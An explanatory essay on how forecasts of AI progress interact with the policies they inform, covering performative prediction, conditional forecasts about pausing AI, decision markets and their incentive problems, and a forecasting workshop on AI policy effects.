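Learning from past errors doesn't help. A forecaster who always publishes last year's growth would alternate between forecasts of 10 and 6, and the government would alternate between full restraint and none, with an average loss of 8. The general result depends on how strongly the government responds. If u = k × (F − 6), the only accurate forecast is (10 + 6k)/(1 + k).

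| Strength of response, k | Forecast that comes true | If the forecaster starts at 10 and repeats last year's growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8.67 | Settles at 8.67 |
| 1 | 8 | Alternates between 10 and 6 |
| 3 | 7 | Swings further every year |

A stronger response brings the accurate forecast closer to the target but makes it harder to reach by trial and error.

If the government acts only when the forecast passes a threshold, there may be no accurate forecast. Suppose it applies restraint of 4 when F is above 8 and none otherwise. Any forecast above 8 leads to growth of 6, and any other forecast leads to growth of 10. There can also be several accurate forecasts. If investors fund AI generously only when forecasters predict fast growth, growth might be 10 when F is above 8 and 6 otherwise. Forecasts of 10 and 6 would then both come true, so forecasters couldn't use accuracy to choose which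 one to publish.

Policy-conditional forecasts avoid this problem. The forecaster would publish growth of 10 with no restraint, 8 with restraint of 2, and 6 with restraint of 4. The government would choose restraint of 4, and growth would be 6, as forecast. Accuracy is a fair test of the forecast for the policy the government adopts, but not of a single forecast published without stating which policy it assumes.

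### Stable forecasts and good forecasts

Computer scientists call this kind of feedback *performative prediction*. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, give the example of a bank that thinks a borrower is likely to default and so charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

"Performative Prediction" defines two kinds of forecast. A forecast is *performatively stable* if it is the best one for the world that results from publishing it. It is *performatively optimal* if no other forecast would have a lower loss in the world that it produced. In a simple case of the paper's coin example, the chance of heads is 70% plus a fifth of the amount by which the forecast exceeds 50%. A forecast of 75% is stable, because heads then comes up 75% of the time. But a forecast of about 83% has a lower average squared error (0.183 instead of 0.188), although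 heads comes up only 77% of the time. The exaggeration makes the coin more predictable, which reduces the error by more than the exaggeration adds.

Even a forecaster who aims only for accuracy can gain by influencing the outcome. A government has other aims, such as keeping growth at 6, so a forecast that suits the forecaster may not suit the government.

Perdomo and colleagues also proved when repeated updating works. It converges on a single stable forecast if

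ε < γ / β,

where ε measures how far outcomes move when the forecast changes, γ is the least curvature of the loss, and β limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change. For squared error, γ/β is 1. In the running example ε is the strength of the government's response, which is why the forecasts settle down when k is 0.5 but not when it is 1.

Under somewhat different conditions, they showed that stable and optimal forecasts are close together when ε is small. Accuracy is therefore a reasonable guide for a forecast that few people act on, but it becomes less reliable as the forecast gains influence. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) points out that stable solutions can be far from optimal and develops methods that aim for the optimum directly. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) confirms that, in general, neither stability nor optimality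 implies the other.

The theory assumes that the same forecast always produces the same response. This is doubtful for AI, where a median forecast of 2027 might lead to hearings one year and a halt in development the next.

### Steering by other people's forecasts

Central banks have considered using private forecasts much as the government in the example does. A bank could take an inflation forecast from professional forecasters, or infer one from asset prices, and change interest rates until the forecast equals its target. *Inflation Forecasts and Monetary Policy* (Bernanke and Woodford, 1997) found that under strict targeting of this kind, there is typically no equilibrium in which people forecast rationally. Looser rules based on forecasts were especially likely to allow more than one equilibrium.

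Strict targeting can fail because a successful policy would remove the information the government needs from the forecast. Suppose growth without restraint is either 10 or 14, and only private forecasters know which. The government wants to adjust restraint until they predict 6. If it succeeded, they would predict 6 in both cases, and the government couldn't tell from the forecast whether it needed restraint of 4 or 8.

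Bernanke and Woodford concluded that private forecasts may contain useful information, but that a central bank still needs its own explicit model of the economy. An AI ministry would need its own model too. It could ask forecasters about growth without restraint, a question on which their answers would still differ, and use its own estimate of b to choose the policy.

Woodford's *The Case for Forecast Targeting as a Monetary Policy Strategy* describes central banks that publish projections based on how they intend to set interest rates, including the Bank of England and the central banks of Sweden, Norway and New Zealand. An AI ministry could similarly publish its planned limits and the growth it expects under them. If growth then differed from the projection, outsiders could ask whether the ministry had changed its policy or misjudged the policy's effect.

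### How a helpful pause can look harmful

Governments are more likely to pause AI when it looks dangerous, and this can make even an effective pause look harmful. Suppose AI is equally likely to be in a dangerous state or a fairly safe one. A pause halves the chance of catastrophe in either state, from 40% to 20% in the dangerous one and from 4% to 2% in the safe one.

Now suppose governments pause 90% of the time when AI is dangerous and 10% of the time when it is safe. Then

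chance of catastrophe given a pause = 0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 2% = 18.2%

chance of catastrophe given no pause = 0.1 × 40% + 0.9 × 4% = 7.6%.

Both numbers are correct conditional probabilities, but they make a pause look more than twice as dangerous as carrying on. The right comparison is between a policy of always pausing (11%) and one of never pausing (22%).

*Prediction market does not imply causation*, by the blogger Dynomight, makes the same point about betting markets. Traders might think nuclear war is more likely if NATO declares a no-fly zone, but partly because the declaration would be a sign that its leaders are aggressive, and so more likely to send tanks too.

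An easy remedy is to ask for the risk without and with a pause separately for each state. The forecasters would then answer 40% and 20% for one state and 4% and 2% for the other, showing that a pause halves the risk in both. But this works only if they can name everything that affects both the decision and the danger. If ministers pause because of secret intelligence, outside forecasters can't ask the right questions.

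### Decision markets and their limits

The economist Robin Hanson coined the term *decision market* for a prediction market in which people forecast what will happen if a particular policy is adopted. *Futarchy* is his proposal to govern by such markets. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) describes a decision market as a set of conditional markets, one for each possible action, and a rule that uses their forecasts to choose an action. For example, one market might forecast the chance of catastrophe if the government pauses, and another the chance if it doesn't. If the government doesn't pause, traders in the first market get their money back.

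These refunds create a problem. As *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (2012) explains, the government makes only one decision, so it can check only one of the forecasts, and ordinary scoring rules no longer guarantee honesty. Suppose a forecaster believes that the chance of serious harm is 30% under policy A and 90% under policy B. The government will choose whichever policy has the lower forecast and pay her

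1 − (outcome − forecast)²,

where the outcome is 1 if harm occurs and 0 if it doesn't. If she is honest, the government chooses A and she earns 0.79 on average. If she says that the chance of harm under A is 95%, the government chooses B. Her forecast of 90% for B is honest, and she earns 0.91. She does better by steering the government towards the more harmful policy because its outcome is easier to predict, and nobody ever checks what she said about A.

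The standard solution is for the government to choose partly at random, so that every policy has some chance of adoption. It then pays the forecaster their score divided by the chance of the policy it adopted. If A has a 99% chance and B a 1% chance, the payment after B is 100 times the score. On average the two forecasts count equally whatever chances the government sets, so the forecaster earns the most by forecasting honestly. Random choice can also remove the bias against pauses, as long as the government compares policies using only cases where it chose the policy at random.

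But the government must sometimes adopt a policy it expects to be worse. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) adds that making such choices rare leads to highly variable payments and large worst-case losses for whoever runs the market. In the example, a 1% chance of choosing B raises the overall chance of harm by only 0.6 percentage points. The bigger difficulty is political, because ministers who drew B would want to draw again, and forecasters who expected that would have less reason to be honest.

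*Prediction Markets are Confounded* describes another approach, in which the government commits in advance to let the market alone decide, so that secret intelligence and ministers' fears cannot influence the choice. Few governments would hand a decision about AI to a market. *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* also argues that the confusion between correlation and cause would remain even without those influences.

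*Proxy Forecasting* proposes scoring forecasters on something the government can observe whichever policy it chooses. For AI, this might be the verdict of an expert panel that reviews every option three years later. The government can then always choose the policy that looks best, but the forecasts are only as reliable as the panel's judgement.

Forecasters may also care which policy is adopted. An AI company would like to avoid restrictions, and someone who campaigns for a pause might exaggerate the danger of continuing development. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) develops scoring rules that keep such people honest. But the payments would have to match what the forecasters stand to gain or lose, so a prize of a few thousand dollars would have little effect on a company with billions at stake. For AI policy, a more practical step is to publish forecasters' interests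 and compare the answers of people on different sides.

### What AI timelines assume

Until recently, even prominent forecasters were unclear about which policies they were assuming. Lifland and colleagues admitted in August that their supplementary materials had implied an adjustment for slowdowns caused by governments, though they had given this little thought and some of them had explicitly assumed the opposite. They now forecast what will happen if AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, which they consider more informative than guessing how likely various slowdowns are.

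This is a clear improvement because their forecast now corresponds roughly to the 10 in the running example, so planners can subtract the effect of a policy from it. The "technically feasible" pace may still be faster than development under today's policies, since companies already hold models back. A ministry that wants to know the effect of a *new* law should also ask for a forecast under existing law.

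Critics object that forecasts that assume no slowdown leave out one of the main things that determine when advanced AI arrives. Governments regulate nuclear power and human cloning tightly, and they might do the same to AI. If regulation delayed AI by 20 years, all these forecasts would look badly wrong. Others reply that governments usually react too late, and that such a forecast misleads nobody if it states its assumption.

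Which forecast is better depends on who is using it. A student choosing a career can't change AI policy and needs to know when advanced AI will arrive, so she should allow for possible slowdowns. A government deciding whether to impose a slowdown needs the dates with and without one. Jurkovic uses his timeline correctly in this respect, because he gives a date "without any slowdown interventions" and then argues for a slowdown.

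Forecasts that assume maximum speed become hard to score once developers slow down. Anthropic has already postponed the main training of its next model, so the assumption no longer holds exactly. If the Automated Coder arrives a year after Kokotajlo's median, scoring his forecast will require estimating how much of that year came from deliberate delay. Forecasters could make this easier by recording now how much time they would add to their forecasts for each month of a specified pause.

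*AI 2040: Plan A* comes closer to giving a date for each policy. In this scenario by the AI Futures Project, superintelligence arrives in 2040 after decisive action by the American and Chinese governments, rather than in 2030 without it. But the project presents the plan as a recommendation, not a prediction. The ten-year delay is what the plan is meant to achieve, and a government would still need a separate forecast of what would happen if it tried the plan.

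### A workshop that asked about policies

In 2023 Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, which had organised that year's open letter calling for a pause, held a two-day workshop to forecast the effects of particular AI policies. About 20 professional forecasters and subject experts took part. The organisers wrote four scenarios for 2030, and the experts listed developments that might lead to each. The organisers and experts then ranked these developments and matched the 20 or so most important with possible policies.

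Most of the resulting questions were about either how likely a policy was if some event happened first or how likely a dangerous development was with and without a policy. Only five or six people answered the average question, and Metaculus said the medians had "low to moderate resilience".

Participants thought AI agents were 90% likely to improve themselves recursively by rewriting the software around their language models if governments did not restrict access to those models. Their estimate was 67% if governments restricted programs that call the models, and 60% if governments also banned the open-source release of powerful models.

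The 67% is easy to misread. Participants gave the access restrictions a 7% chance of adoption by 2027, and both policies together a 5% chance. In most of the futures where the restrictions exist, the ban therefore exists too. If the medians fit together, the chance of self-improvement with the restrictions alone is about 85%, since

(5 × 60% + 2 × 85%) / 7 ≈ 67%.

The restrictions alone would then lower the chance by only about five points, not 23. This calculation is very sensitive to rounding, but it shows why question writers should specify what happens to other policies.

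The workshop also found a clear case of policy responding to danger. Participants put the chance of American compute restrictions by 2025 at 30% if a moderate AI catastrophe came first, and 10% if it didn't. If such a catastrophe had an even chance of happening, its probability would be 75% given compute restrictions and 44% without them. The restrictions in this calculation come after the catastrophe, so they can't have caused it.

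Participants also thought compute restrictions would have the side effect of raising the chance of more than ten developers at the frontier in 2030 from 51% to 68%, because the leaders could no longer extend their lead by buying more compute. Having more competitors might intensify the race, but the group that studied this expected the slowdown from the restrictions to matter more.

A ministry could repeat the exercise with a larger panel and more precise questions. It could ask participants to assume that compute restrictions begin on a given date, rather than asking about futures "in which compute restrictions exist". It could state the restrictions' scope and duration, and have participants assume that everything known today and all other laws stay the same. It could also ask how companies would respond if they expected the restrictions to last one year or ten years.
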